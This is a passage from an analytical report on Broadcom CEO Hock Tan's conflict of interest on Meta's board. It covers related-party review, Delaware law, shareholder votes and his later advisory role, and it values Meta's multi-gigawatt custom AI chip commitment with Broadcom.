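2. The legal department refers the deal to the audit and privacy committee if it is worth more than $120,000 and the insider has a direct or indirect material interest in it.
3. The committee decides whether to approve the deal. If the insider is a member of the committee or has ties to one, that member must recuse himself, or the compensation, nominating and governance committee must review and approve the deal instead.
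4. If nobody obtained approval in advance, the deal goes through the legal department to the committee afterwards. The committee can ratify it, amend it, terminate it or rescind it.

The Broadcom purchases were so far above the threshold that the legal department effectively had to refer them, and the real choice came at the third step.

If Tan recused himself in April 2026, only Killefer and Travis were left to review the deal. A year earlier, four directors would probably have been left. In May 2025, shortly before Meta reorganized its committees, Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025) rated every member of the audit committee except Tan as independent. It put the independent share at 80%, which implies five members. Glass Lewis is a proxy adviser, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings.

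The compensation, nominating and governance committee had four members: Peggy Alford, John Elkann, Andrew Houston and Tony Xu. All four held senior posts at companies that bought advertising from Meta, and Houston's company, Dropbox, also sold it data storage. None had a background in chips. But sending the deal to them looks like the better safeguard. They didn't sit on a three-person committee with Tan, and they already had to consider his ties to Broadcom in their annual review of every outside director's independence.

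One of the two committees probably did review the Broadcom arrangements. The SEC's related-party rule, Item 404, requires a company to identify any reported transaction for which it did not follow its own policy, and Meta identified none. This evidence is indirect and does not show who reviewed the arrangements, when they met or what they looked at.

Meta's summary of the policy also gives no standard for approval, such as requiring terms at least as good as an unrelated supplier would offer. For business travel on the private plane of its chief operating officer, Javier Olivan, Meta told shareholders that it pays him "an amount commensurate with market rates" under a written policy that two board committees oversee. It made no similar statement about its payments to Broadcom, which were about 12,000 times as large. A market rate is much harder to find for a custom chip than for a charter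 flight, but Meta could still have told shareholders whether it had asked another chip designer for a price.

Meta's summary also does not specify whether the committee reviews each contract, sets a yearly ceiling or approves the relationship as a whole. Broadcom was already a supplier when Tan joined the board, and a relationship like this produces many orders and contracts over several years. If the committee approved the whole relationship in 2024, when the latest yearly total was about $500 million, it would have approved something much smaller than what followed.

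The April 2026 deal required Meta to decide both that it should buy several generations of chips from Broadcom and that it could do so while Broadcom's chief executive sat on its board. Meta did not name who made either decision in the governance and related-party sections of its proxy statement, which it issued two days after announcing the deal. It said that the board sometimes sets up special committees of independent directors for particular matters, but not that it had set one up for Broadcom. If Meta relied on recusal and completed the review in the last days before the announcement, one of the two remaining reviewers, Travis, had already given notice that she was leaving the board.

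### Kimmitt and his law firm

Meta's 2026 proxy statement describes another director's conflict in more detail than Tan's. It has nine sentences about Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director, and his law firm, WilmerHale. It has three about Tan and Broadcom, one of which only refers readers to the page with the Broadcom total.

Meta paid far less in Kimmitt's case. In *Meta's Fees to WilmerHale Tick Up During Busy Litigation Year*, Hutchinson (2026) calculated from WilmerHale's revenue that Meta had paid the firm between $48.3 million and $64.4 million in 2025. Broadcom received at least 35 times as much. WilmerHale's fees had been higher in 2022, at $75 million, while Meta's payments to Broadcom kept rising.

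Meta described three protections. WilmerHale had walled Kimmitt off from its work for Meta. Meta's legal group, not Kimmitt, chose the firm, for its "experience, expertise, and efficiency". The compensation, nominating and governance committee had examined the firm's work for Meta and Meta's reasons for hiring it.

Broadcom could not have kept Tan away from Meta's business the way a law firm can keep one senior lawyer away from one client, because a chief executive cannot ignore a customer that is about to order chips by the gigawatt.

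Meta could have matched the other two protections, because both depended on its own conduct. It could have reported that its engineers chose Broadcom on technical grounds, that Tan had no part in the choice and that a named committee had reviewed the contracts. It could also have described an information barrier on its own side, for example by confirming that Tan did not receive board papers about chip suppliers. Meta may well have handled the conflict this way, since companies often handle conflicts more carefully than they describe them, but shareholders had to trust that it did.

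The difference in disclosure affected how outsiders judged the two men. Glass Lewis objected in principle to both relationships in 2025, because directors may have to weigh their own interests against those of shareholders. It accepted Kimmitt as independent because Meta's account of the safeguards had eased its concerns, but it classified Tan as an affiliate of Meta. More detail might have helped Tan a little, but his position was worse than Kimmitt's because he ran the supplier.

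### What a director hears outside the vote

Recusal keeps a director out of a decision, but not out of the earlier discussions in which he learns about spending plans and rival suppliers. Suppose the board hears in March that a chip from one of Broadcom's rivals is six months behind schedule. In April it votes on a contract with Broadcom, and Tan recuses himself. He has obeyed the policy, and he may have told no one at Broadcom what he heard. But he has the final say on how low a price Broadcom will accept, and he now knows that Meta has fewer alternatives than its negotiators admit. He can't forget that, even if he tries to ignore it. This risk comes from holding both roles, and it is not evidence that Tan misused anything he heard.

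Meta's committee structure offered some protection against the conflict. The risk and strategy committee, set up in June 2025, reviews technology plans and possible partnerships, and Meta does not list Tan as a member. But the committee met only twice in 2025, and every committee reports regularly to the full board. The full board also oversaw AI strategy and infrastructure, so a director who left every discussion that touched on chips would have missed much of the board's most important work that year.

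Tan's seat on the audit and privacy committee also gave him a view of Meta's finances. Its members review the quarterly accounts and oversee significant financial matters such as treasury policy, so they can learn about spending and commitments before the public does. Knowing when a customer will spend is useful to a supplier, even if the information doesn't name any suppliers.

Independent directors also meet regularly without management present, and Meta has all of them evaluate Zuckerberg's performance as chief executive. The board counted Tan as independent, so he was among those evaluating the chief executive of his own customer. Related-party review covers transactions, so it would not catch this conflict. Tan had an obvious reason to be generous, although a poor evaluation would have had little effect because Zuckerberg controls the votes.

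Broadcom also designs chips for Meta's competitors, which created a conflict in the other direction. It has worked with Google on custom AI chips for years, and in October 2025 it announced a partnership with OpenAI. Tan therefore knew things about those companies' plans that Meta's board would have wanted to know, and Google and OpenAI had to trust him to meet his obligation not to share them.

This made him less useful as a director than his experience suggests. Tan had to withhold some of the most valuable things he knew, which a chip expert without such ties could have shared, and the other directors could not tell what he was leaving out.

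### How Broadcom pays him

In September 2025, about a year and a half after Tan joined Meta's board, Broadcom's board gave him a large new incentive to sell AI chips. It granted him performance stock units, which are promised shares whose number depends on meeting a target. According to Broadcom's 2026 proxy statement, the grant was meant to keep him in charge through fiscal 2030.

Tan receives 610,521 Broadcom shares if the company's AI revenue reaches the target of $90 billion, according to The Star's *Broadcom CEO set for payout* (2025). *Broadcom Ties CEO Fortune to Explosive AI Revenue Targets* reports that he gets nothing unless AI revenue exceeds $60 billion, and up to three times as many shares, about 1.83 million, if it exceeds $120 billion. Broadcom will measure AI revenue over the best four consecutive quarters between fiscal 2028 and fiscal 2030, and Tan must stay in his job until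 the end of that period.

Broadcom's AI chip revenue grew 65% in fiscal 2025, to $20.2 billion. Broadcom attributed the growth to custom accelerators, the kind of chip it develops with Meta. So when Broadcom made the award, AI chip sales had to triple for Tan to earn anything from it, and grow about sixfold for him to earn the maximum. Broadcom could hardly grow that fast without much larger orders from its existing big customers.

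Meta was one of those customers. Its payments in 2025 equaled about 11% of Broadcom's AI revenue, although some of the money may have been for other products. In April 2026 the companies extended their partnership through 2029, so it covers much of the period that counts for Tan's award.

Tan's reported Broadcom pay for 2025 was $205.3 million, including $202.4 million in equity awards, according to GuruFocus' *Broadcom CEO Pay Jumps to $205.3 Million on AI Push*. His salary was about $1.2 million. A disclosure that Meta filed with the California Secretary of State lists $1,926,740 in compensation for Tan as a director, apparently for 2024, his first year. That is about a hundredth of the value of his Broadcom equity awards.

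Broadcom's award was not unusual, since shareholders generally want a chief executive's pay to depend on results and AI was the company's fastest-growing business. But it made Tan's conflict at Meta more direct and personal. Before September 2025, a large order from Meta benefited him mainly by helping Broadcom's share price. Afterwards, it also counted toward a revenue target that would determine how many shares he received.

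Meta's board did not mention the award when it found Tan independent seven months later, so shareholders could not tell how much weight, if any, the board had given it.

### The defense, and what Delaware law requires

Meta had a reasonable defense. It published its total spending with Broadcom every year, so investors knew about the conflict and could track its growth. Its policy kept Tan from reviewing his own company's deals. He had one of fourteen board votes, and managers, not directors, normally negotiate with suppliers. The board also gained a member who understood chips, which was why Zuckerberg had wanted him at the time Meta announced the appointment.

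The weak point in this defense is that recusing Tan from discussions about chips would avoid the conflict only by depriving Meta of his knowledge in the decisions for which it had recruited him. He could probably still help in some ways, such as by explaining how chip factories allocate their capacity or questioning plans for Meta's data centers, but these opportunities narrowed as Broadcom became involved in more of what Meta was building.

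The defense is stronger in law. Meta listed Delaware as its state of incorporation in its report on the 2025 annual meeting, and a company's state of incorporation supplies the law on its directors' duties. Delaware does not forbid a company to buy from a business that one of its directors runs. Section 144 of its corporation law protects such a deal if any one of these conditions holds:

- Disinterested directors who know the material facts approve it in good faith.
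- Disinterested shareholders approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
- The deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

Delaware's legislature strengthened this protection in March 2025. Previously, meeting one of the conditions only kept a contract from being void or voidable because of the director's interest, and a court could still consider whether the directors had breached their duties. Under the amended section, meeting a condition also shields directors and officers from damages and other court remedies based on the conflict. Directors who approve a deal must now act without gross negligence.

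The 2025 amendments also made it harder to challenge the directors who approve deals. If the board of a listed company has found a director independent under the exchange's rules, courts presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which he or she is not a party. A shareholder who sues needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome that presumption. Killefer, Travis and the members of the compensation, nominating and governance committee would have benefited from this presumption.

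Read literally, the presumption might even have covered Tan, because Meta's board had found him independent and the contract was with Broadcom, not with him. But it would have been easy to rebut in court, because a chief executive whose stock award depends on AI sales has a material interest in a large sale of AI chips.

Section 144 does not require an interested director to leave the room, so Meta's policy was stricter than the law. If either committee approved the April 2026 deal knowing the main facts, a lawsuit based on Tan's conflict would probably fail. The approval would protect the directors even if Meta got a bad price, because a court would not need to examine the price. The protection covers only the transaction. If Tan had used Meta's confidential plans to help Broadcom, he would have breached his duty of loyalty to Meta, and approval of the contract would not excuse that.

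### How shareholders voted on Tan

Meta's shareholders voted on Tan twice. They can vote for a candidate or withhold their vote. The last column excludes Zuckerberg's votes, on the assumption that he cast them all for Tan.

| Annual meeting | For | Withheld | Share withheld | Estimate without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 4,911 million | 114 million | 2.3% | About 7% |
| May 2025 | 4,738 million | 255 million | 5.1% | About 16% |

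Opposition to Tan more than doubled in a year. Between the two votes, Meta disclosed in its 2025 proxy statement that its payments to Broadcom had almost doubled, and Glass Lewis recommended that shareholders withhold their votes from Tan, which might explain the increase.

Glass Lewis objected to Tan's election because he sat on the audit committee, which it thought should consist entirely of independent directors, not simply because he ran a supplier. It also warned that a company may choose its suppliers less well when one of them belongs to a director. Moving Tan off the committee would have resolved the committee objection, though Glass Lewis would still have counted him as an affiliate.

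John Arnold is a useful comparison because he joined the board on the same day as Tan but did not run a major supplier. In 2024, shareholders withheld about 6 million votes from Arnold and 114 million from Tan. In 2025, they withheld 44 million from Arnold and 255 million from Tan. Some investors evidently distinguished between the two from the start, even though payments to Broadcom were far smaller then.

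Still, six of the fifteen candidates had more votes withheld than Tan in 2025, including Zuckerberg. Alford and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen each had almost 700 million withheld. Glass Lewis opposed both, partly because Meta had not acted on a proposal for equal voting rights that most outside shareholders supported.

None of this could have cost Tan his seat. Meta elects directors by plurality, so the candidates with the most votes fill the available seats. When there are as many candidates as seats, each needs only one vote, and withholding a vote is only a protest. Even under a majority rule, Zuckerberg could have elected anyone he supported with his roughly 61% of the votes.

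At Meta's 2026 annual meeting, for example, Elkann kept his seat even though he had missed more than a quarter of his meetings the year before. The official count was 4,110 million votes for him and 859 million withheld. The newsletter post *Meta AGM Results* calculated that without Zuckerberg's shares, only 44.6% of the votes supported him.

A protest can still influence a board that cares about its large investors, and Meta held talks with more than 50 shareholders in its 2025 program. But the board kept Tan on the audit committee after the 2025 vote, and when it reorganized its committees a month later, it gave him one of the three seats on the new committee. He was not a candidate in 2026, so shareholders never voted on him after Meta disclosed that its payments to Broadcom had reached $2.3 billion.

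## What changes when a director becomes an adviser?

When Tan's term ended on May 27, 2026, he lost his vote on Meta's board and his right to see its papers, and most of his legal duties to the company ended. These legally come with being a director, and an adviser doesn't have them automatically. Tan's obligations as an adviser, and what he gets in return, depend mainly on his agreement with Meta.

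### The known terms

Meta asked Tan to advise on its custom chip roadmap and help shape its infrastructure investments. In its April announcement, the company did not mention a contract, pay, a start date, length of service, or any terms on confidentiality or recusal.

The two tasks carry different risks. Broadcom already helps Meta draw up its chip roadmap, the plan of which chips to build and when, so Tan would probably have discussed it with Meta under any title. Infrastructure investments are a wider subject. Meta says it takes "a portfolio approach" to AI chips, choosing a suitable processor for each kind of work, so it has to decide how much of the budget goes to MTIA and how much to GPUs from Broadcom's competitors. If Tan advises on that split, he is advising on a decision that affects Broadcom's market share.

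Meta's proxy statement, issued two days after the announcement, listed no advisory agreement among its related-party transactions. Tan was still a director, so the SEC's related-party rule, Item 404, would normally have required Meta to disclose any existing plan to pay him more than $120,000 for advice. The omission suggests that the role was unpaid or paid no more than that, or that the two sides had not settled the terms.

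Companies generally do not have to publish their agreements with advisers, so the lack of a public contract is weak evidence that none exists. Meta would be careless to show a supplier's chief executive its investment plans without a written confidentiality agreement. Its contracts with Broadcom probably include confidentiality clauses, but these usually cover what two companies share for their joint work and may not cover what Tan hears about Nvidia.

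### The two roles compared

| | Director | Adviser | What settles it for an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the board | One vote | None | Law |
| Election | Shareholders vote every year | Meta picks him without a shareholder vote | Law |
| Duty to Meta | Care and loyalty | Usually only what he agrees to | Mostly contract |
| Board papers | Legal right to inspect records for board work | Sees what Meta chooses to show him | Contract and Meta's managers |
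| Confidentiality | Part of the duty of loyalty | A promise, plus the old duty for what he learned on the board | Contract and law |
| Pay | Standard, capped and published | Open to negotiation | Contract |
| Share-dealing reports | Due within two business days | None, with a narrow exception just after he leaves | Law |
| Related-party policy | A board committee must consent to Broadcom deals | Not on the list of people covered | Meta's own policy |

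The most important change is in Tan's legal duty, because as an adviser he can be loyal to Broadcom alone. A supplier who gives a customer self-serving advice usually breaks no law unless he deceives the customer. A court can find a duty of loyalty in a relationship of special trust, but it would be reluctant to find one between two large companies with their own lawyers.

Meta's directors seldom pay damages for breaching their duty of care, because the company's charter limits their liability as far as Delaware law permits. Delaware does not let a company waive damages for disloyalty. When Tan left the board, he therefore stopped owing a director's duty of loyalty, which was the duty more likely to cost him money.

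Some of that duty survives his departure. Delaware courts can hold a former director liable for misusing confidential information acquired on the board, so Tan cannot give Broadcom something he heard at a March board meeting just because his term ended in May. But Meta would have to prove that he had misused board information, and he could have learned much of the same information legitimately as Meta's supplier.

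Tan's access to information narrowed in most areas. Directors see papers on lawsuits, acquisitions, budgets and the performance of senior managers, which an adviser on chips doesn't need. But he might now see more about chips, because directors mostly work from summaries, while someone advising on a roadmap needs dates, specifications and alternatives. Meta's recusal policy also gave the company a reason to keep some of that material from Tan while he was on the board, and Meta has not announced an equivalent policy for him as an adviser.

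As an adviser, Tan can sell Meta shares without filing a report, so outsiders can no longer follow his dealings. US directors report changes in their holdings on the SEC's Form 4. *Director's Dealing 2025* (FinancialReports, 2025) reproduces one of Tan's filings, which shows that he received 969 Meta shares on May 15, 2025, and then held 1,893. Meta's share-ownership guidelines for directors also no longer apply to him. He still may not trade on inside information, because that ban covers anyone who receives it in confidence.

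An adviser is easier to remove than a director, which is an advantage of the new role. Meta's managers can stop consulting Tan whenever they like, unless a contract guarantees him a term, whereas ordinarily only shareholders can remove a director mid-term. But nobody outside management has to review an adviser's work. By contrast, an outside firm interviews every Meta director each year as part of an assessment that includes feedback on each individual.

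### Meta's other advisers

Dina Powell McCormick also moved from Meta's board to an advisory role, four months before Tan announced his move. On December 19, 2025, the day she resigned from the board, a person familiar with the matter said she was considering an advisory role focused on investments and strategic counsel, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Board Member Powell McCormick Resigns After Eight Months* (2025). She took the role before the end of the year. By February 15 she was Meta's president and vice chairman, according to Inside Arbitrage's listing of her share dealings from that date.

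Her time as an adviser therefore lasted less than two months and was a step toward a management job. For part of that time she also worked elsewhere. Her biography in the proxy statement lists her at BDT & MSD Partners, an advisory and investment firm, until 2026. An adviser on investments who works for an investment firm has a possible conflict, much as Tan does. But Meta's related-party section for 2025 lists no deal with BDT & MSD, and she soon became a Meta executive, with an officer's duties and reporting requirements. Tan, by contrast, has a full-time job at Broadcom, the supplier, which wants him to stay in it through fiscal 2030.

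Powell McCormick now helps lead Meta Compute, the group responsible for the company's computing infrastructure. Tan's advice on infrastructure investments probably goes to her team, although Meta has not said whom he advises.

Patrick Collison and Charles Songhurst made the opposite move, from adviser to director. Songhurst joined both the Meta Advisory Group and the board in 2024. Collison was in the group from 2024 to 2025 and then became a director. The group served as a trial period that let Zuckerberg see how useful they were before offering them board seats. Tan had a similar trial as an informal adviser in 2023, before he became a director, so he has now returned to advising.

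Collison's case is closest to Tan's in that he too runs a company that sells services to Meta. It also shows how much disclosure depends on a board seat. Collison had been advising Meta since the year before he became a director, but he did not have to report his Meta shares until he joined the board. The board then had to weigh his outside interests when it judged his independence, so shareholders learned that in 2025 Meta had invested in partnerships managed by the venture capital firm NFDG, including an entity in which Collison held a stake. If he had stayed in the Advisory Group, Meta would probably not have had to disclose that interest.

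The same proxy statement contains some evidence about what Meta pays advisers. SEC rules require companies to include consulting fees under "all other compensation" in the table of directors' pay, which covers anyone who served on the board during the year. Collison and Powell McCormick each spent part of 2025 as an adviser and part as a director, and Meta reported nothing for either of them in that column, which suggests it did not pay them for advice that year. Powell McCormick's case is weak evidence because she was an adviser for at most twelve days of 2025, but Collison's is better evidence that Meta expects some outside executives to advise it without pay.

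### What Tan gave up

Meta valued Tan's pay for 2025 at $543,272. He received $122,000 of that in cash, including $70,000 in standard fees for sitting on the board and its audit committee. The rest of the cash was for extra meetings and any temporary committee work. The other $421,272 was the value of 600 restricted stock units (RSUs), which vest, or become ordinary shares, only after a director has served for a set time. Meta's share price had fallen by the time they vested on May 15, 2026, and they were then worth about $371,000.

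Tan was also still collecting the grant of about $1 million in RSUs that Meta gives a new director. It vests in sixteen quarterly installments. FinancialReports puts Tan's quarterly installment at 167 shares and the first one in May 2024, which is enough to estimate what was left when he stepped down:

- At the end of 2025, he had 1,505 of these RSUs.
- About 334 vested in February and May 2026, while he was still a director.
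- That left about 1,171, due in seven more installments through February 2028.

Tan probably lost all his remaining RSUs when his term ended because, according to Meta's proxy statement, each installment vested only if he was "a member of our board of directors" on the vesting date. The RSUs were worth about $724,000 at $618.43 a share, the price Inside Arbitrage lists for another director's transaction on May 15.

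There is a small chance that Tan could keep collecting the shares as an adviser, because the footnote to his Form 4 requires only "continued service" and some companies' share plans count consulting as service. But the proxy statement's more specific wording and Powell McCormick's case both suggest that advising doesn't count. On the day she resigned, Meta canceled 2,037 of her RSUs, worth about $1.3 million at the year-end share price, even though she was about to become an adviser.

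Resigning and declining to run again also had different financial consequences. Powell McCormick resigned mid-term and lost both her annual grant and her longer one. Tan stayed until the annual meeting, so he kept his 600 annual RSUs. He would have kept them even if the meeting had come before May 15, because Meta lets a director who does not run again collect the annual grant on the day of the meeting.

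A Form 4 probably won't show what happened to Tan's 1,171 RSUs, because directors generally don't have to report awards that lapse without payment. Meta confirmed the cancellation of Powell McCormick's RSUs in a footnote to its next proxy statement, and may do the same for Tan's in 2027.

The $724,000 Tan lost by leaving the board was less than a day and a half of his reported pay from Broadcom for 2025, so it is unlikely to have affected his decision. The loss also did little to change his incentives, because he kept the Meta shares he already had. Those would come to about 3,160 shares, worth roughly $2 million, if he never sold any or gave any up for tax. A stake of that size gives him some interest in Meta's success, but far less than he has in Broadcom's AI sales.

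If Meta pays Tan for advice, it has more freedom than it had when he was a director. Its policy limits a director's pay to $1 million a year after the first year, but no such limit applies to an adviser. Meta can also pay consultants in stock. The board's compensation committee lets a subcommittee of Peggy Alford, chief financial officer Susan Li and chief legal officer C.J. Mahoney approve those awards, and any of the three can act alone. Under the arrangement described in the proxy statement, a single Meta executive could therefore approve a stock award for Tan once he had left the board. Before then, accepting an advisory fee would have broken the rules for audit committee members.

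### When the Broadcom figures stop

Meta should still have to publish what it paid Broadcom in 2026. Item 404 applies to anyone who was a director at any time in the reporting period. For Meta's proxy statement due in spring 2027, that period starts on January 1, 2026, and Tan was a director for almost five months of it.

The rule is more naturally read to include payments from the whole year, though a company might try to report only those made before May 27. Meta's practice supports the whole-year reading, since in 2024 it reported payments from before Tan joined the board.

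The 2028 proxy statement will cover the period since January 1, 2027. Tan will have been off the board for that whole period, so Meta can leave Broadcom out unless he returns or becomes a Meta executive. The 2026 total will probably be the last one Meta discloses, although the chip partnership runs through 2029.

Other filings are unlikely to show how much Meta pays Broadcom. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, and Meta provided about 3.6% of Broadcom's in 2025. Even if Meta passed 10%, those rules would not require Broadcom to name it. Meta does not publish a list of what it pays each supplier.

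Disclosure of any fee for Tan's advice will follow the same timetable. He served on the board in 2026, so the table of directors' pay in the 2027 proxy statement should include whatever Meta paid him for consulting in 2026. That table will be shareholders' best chance to find out whether the role is paid, because Meta will not normally have to disclose fees for 2027 or later.

Meta's summary of its related-party policy does not list former directors or advisers among the insiders whose deals need a committee's approval. Meta can therefore probably sign a new contract with Broadcom without asking the audit and privacy committee, even during the months of 2026 for which it must still disclose the payments. The full board can still ask to approve a contract because of its size, as it could with any supplier.

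This treats Broadcom like Nvidia and AMD, which is reasonable if Tan is now just the head of another supplier. But Meta did not announce an advisory role for the head of either company. Meta could avoid the objection by continuing to publish the Broadcom total for as long as Tan advises it, which would take little effort.

### Two readings of the move

On the favorable reading, Meta removed the conflict of interest from its board, where it did the most harm. Its directors can now compare Broadcom's offer with a competitor's without asking a colleague to leave the room. None of the three members of the audit and privacy committee runs a chip supplier, and Tan, who runs one, no longer helps to evaluate Zuckerberg. Tan's position is also cleaner, because he no longer has to serve both the buyer and the seller.

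Meta promised only that Tan would give guidance, and an adviser cannot approve a contract or give orders to Meta's engineers. Tom's Hardware therefore overstated the new role when it wrote that it would allow him to "control" Meta's custom chip plans. It is still reasonable to worry that Tan lost his duties as a director and kept his influence. While he was on the board, the remedy for his conflict of interest was to keep him away from decisions about Broadcom's chips, but his job is now to advise on those chips.

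Suppliers routinely advise their customers, however, and would be expected to do so on a custom chip. Meta has to ask Broadcom what is feasible, what it will cost and when a factory can make it. In April the companies described their plans as "a shared roadmap to co-design and scale the hardware", which would be hard to draw up without talking to each other. Meta's own engineers can test what Tan tells them, its managers choose the suppliers, and its board oversees the largest commitments. They also know that he works for Broadcom, which makes his bias easier to discount than that of a director, who is supposed to be on Meta's side.

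Meta can check Tan's technical advice more easily than his advice on investments. If he says that a certain type of memory will be scarce next year, Meta can ask the companies that make it. But whether to fill a new data center with MTIA chips or GPUs depends on guesses about what Meta's models will need in several years, and nobody can check those guesses until the money is spent. Tan knows enough to make a persuasive case for either choice, but he gains only if Meta chooses MTIA.

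A few written terms would deal with much of this. Meta could limit Tan to advice on chips that Broadcom is already designing for it, keep the prices and schedules of Broadcom's competitors from him, and leave him out of any comparison between Broadcom and another supplier. Meta may have set all of these terms, but it included none of them in its description of the role.

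## What did the chip deal commit Meta to, and what has it bought since?

In April 2026, Meta committed to more than 1 gigawatt of custom chips developed with Broadcom. Neither company published a price, but based on Broadcom's figures, the first gigawatt appears to be worth between $11 billion and $20 billion. Meta has since ordered that first gigawatt and expanded its purchases from Nvidia and AMD, which compete with Broadcom for the same budget.

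### What is firm and what is planned

Meta's commitment is measured in gigawatts, the electrical power the computing hardware draws, rather than the number of chips. As chips become more powerful, fewer of them fill a gigawatt and each costs more. The companies did not say whether their figure counts only the chips or also cooling and other surrounding equipment.

Meta firmly committed only to the first phase of the deal, which it described as "a commitment that exceeds 1GW". Zuckerberg spoke of "multiple gigawatts over time" without giving a number or a date, and in their joint press release the companies wrote of "plans to extend through 2029". They also promised several generations of MTIA chips, including one made on a 2-nanometer process, a very recent manufacturing technology, and said Broadcom's Ethernet equipment would connect the clusters, but they gave no volumes for the chips or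 the equipment.

On June 3, a week after his term on Meta's board ended, Tan told analysts that Broadcom had received Meta's order for the first gigawatt, according to the transcript published by VectorShift. The order covered custom chips and networking, with deliveries starting in the second half of 2027. Meta may well have placed it while Tan was still a director.

Tan added that he expected Meta to deploy 3 GW through the end of 2028, but he described only the first gigawatt as ordered. Unless the contract contains undisclosed penalties, Meta could take the first phase and stop, although it would then need another way to build later chips.

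### What the first gigawatt is worth

There are two usable estimates of Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt, and both come from analysts' questions to Tan.

On the June call, Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen recalled that Broadcom had spoken of $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt. Tan did not dispute the range, and said that Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt would rise from one chip generation to the next. Earlier on the call, he had described dollars per gigawatt as "relatively stable", so his answers do little to narrow the range.

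Broadcom's September forecasts point lower. It expected AI chip revenue of about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the call. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein added up the gigawatts Tan had listed for his customers and got roughly 10 for the first year and 20 for the second. The division is simple:

- Fiscal 2027: $115 billion ÷ 10 GW = $11.5 billion per gigawatt
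- Fiscal 2028: $230 billion ÷ 20 GW = $11.5 billion per gigawatt

Rasgon put the revenue per gigawatt at $11 billion to $12 billion. That may be a little low, because Tan replied that he did not expect all 30 GW to be running within the two years. If Broadcom earned the same $345 billion from 25 GW, the figure would be $13.8 billion. But the forecast includes networking parts for clusters built on other companies' processors, which makes the revenue per gigawatt look too high.

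The first gigawatt is probably worth $11 billion to $20 billion to Broadcom. The lower half of that range is more likely because it follows from the company's current forecasts, but the figures are averages across very different chips, and Meta's could cost more or less. Three gigawatts would be worth $33 billion to $60 billion.

The estimates for the first gigawatt range from almost five to nearly nine times what Meta paid Broadcom in all of 2025. They are less dramatic compared with Meta's total spending, since the company expected capital expenditures of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 alone, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026). Broadcom's revenue is only part of the cost of a gigawatt, because Meta must pay separately for buildings, power and the rest of the hardware.

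If Tan had stayed on Meta's board, he might have passed Nasdaq's 5% independence test for another year or more. Broadcom's reported and forecast revenue for fiscal 2026 totals about $106 billion, so the limit on Meta's payments would be about $5.3 billion, well above what anyone could have estimated in April. Given the delivery date, most of the money for the new order should also fall due after that year. 2027 was the likelier year for him to fail, because half a gigawatt would cost Meta $5.5 billion to $10 billion and the limit, on Broadcom's forecasts, would be above $8 billion.

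### Decisions an adviser could affect

Tan advises Meta on its custom chip roadmap and its broader infrastructure investments. His role covers at least four kinds of decisions, and Broadcom has a stake in each.

| Decision | Broadcom gains if Meta | Broadcom loses if Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips Meta designs itself | Plans more generations of MTIA and gives them more kinds of work | Keeps MTIA for ranking posts and ads and buys chips for everything else |
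| Which partner builds them | Uses Broadcom for every generation | Gives some generations to another design company |
| How much goes to custom chips | Fills new data centers with MTIA | Fills them with GPUs from Nvidia or AMD |
| Whose network connects them | Uses Broadcom's Ethernet parts, even between GPUs | Buys Nvidia's networking equipment |

Tan's advice would be hardest to take at face value on Meta's choice of partner. *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google* (Liu, 2026) reports that chip industry sources expected Broadcom and Qualcomm to remain key partners of Meta and described Taiwan's MediaTek as another, with Arm also involved. MediaTek and Broadcom already compete at Google, where each works on a version of the TPU, Google's custom AI chip. In September, Tan told investors that Broadcom was shipping its version ahead of MediaTek's, even though work on MediaTek's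 had started earlier. If that is right, Meta should know it, but it would be hearing it from MediaTek's competitor.

Google's example also shows that a big customer can keep Broadcom and still use another supplier. Tan said in June that he would like to win every TPU design but expected Google to have "some diversity of sources". Meta could do the same, and an impartial adviser would at least want it to consider it, because a second supplier gives some protection against delays and high prices.

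Tan's interest and Meta's may coincide on the split between custom chips and GPUs. He told analysts that a custom chip does the same work as a GPU for less than half the cost. Rasgon had just contrasted Broadcom's $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt with a competitor's figure, apparently about $40 billion. These numbers don't fairly measure value, because a gigawatt of one chip can do more work than a gigawatt of another, and custom chips are less flexible. Still, advice to buy more MTIA chips could be right for Meta as well as good for Broadcom.

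Networking accounted for almost 40% of Broadcom's AI revenue in the quarter it reported in June. Kirsten Spears, then its chief financial officer, said networking had "very rich margins" while custom accelerators had lower ones, so Broadcom makes more profit on a dollar of network sales than on a dollar of MTIA sales. It can also sell Meta networking equipment when Meta chooses another company's processors. Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip business, said in September that even large AI companies that did not build custom chips with Broadcom used its latest switch, the Tomahawk 6.

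Broadcom's interests therefore depend on more than whether Meta chooses MTIA or GPUs. Broadcom can do reasonably well from a cluster of AMD processors connected by its switches, but much worse from one in which Nvidia supplies both the processors and the network. It may also earn something when Meta uses Google's TPUs, which Broadcom supplies to Google. TPUs now run in Meta's data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*.

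### How far MTIA has got

Meta said in April that it was developing and deploying four new generations of MTIA within two years. The first, MTIA 300, has special engines that handle the traffic between chips, as Krishnamurthy and Bland explained in August. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging results, and managing that exchange takes time away from calculation.

Meta planned to put its next chip into production in September and to roughly double its computing capacity, according to *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Reuters. Tan confirmed the approximate timing on September 2, when he said Broadcom expected "production shipments" of an MTIA chip in the quarter that had just begun. *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (Wheatley, 2026) also reported his remark.

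Tan did not name the generation, but it was most likely the MTIA 400. In mid-September, Meta was still testing the MTIA 450, also called Arke, and planned to deploy it in 2027 along with another chip, Astrid, according to The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026). This also fits Tan's expectation that Broadcom would deliver three generations between September 2026 and the end of 2027, since three of Meta's four remained after the MTIA 300. By both companies' accounts, the program was on schedule.

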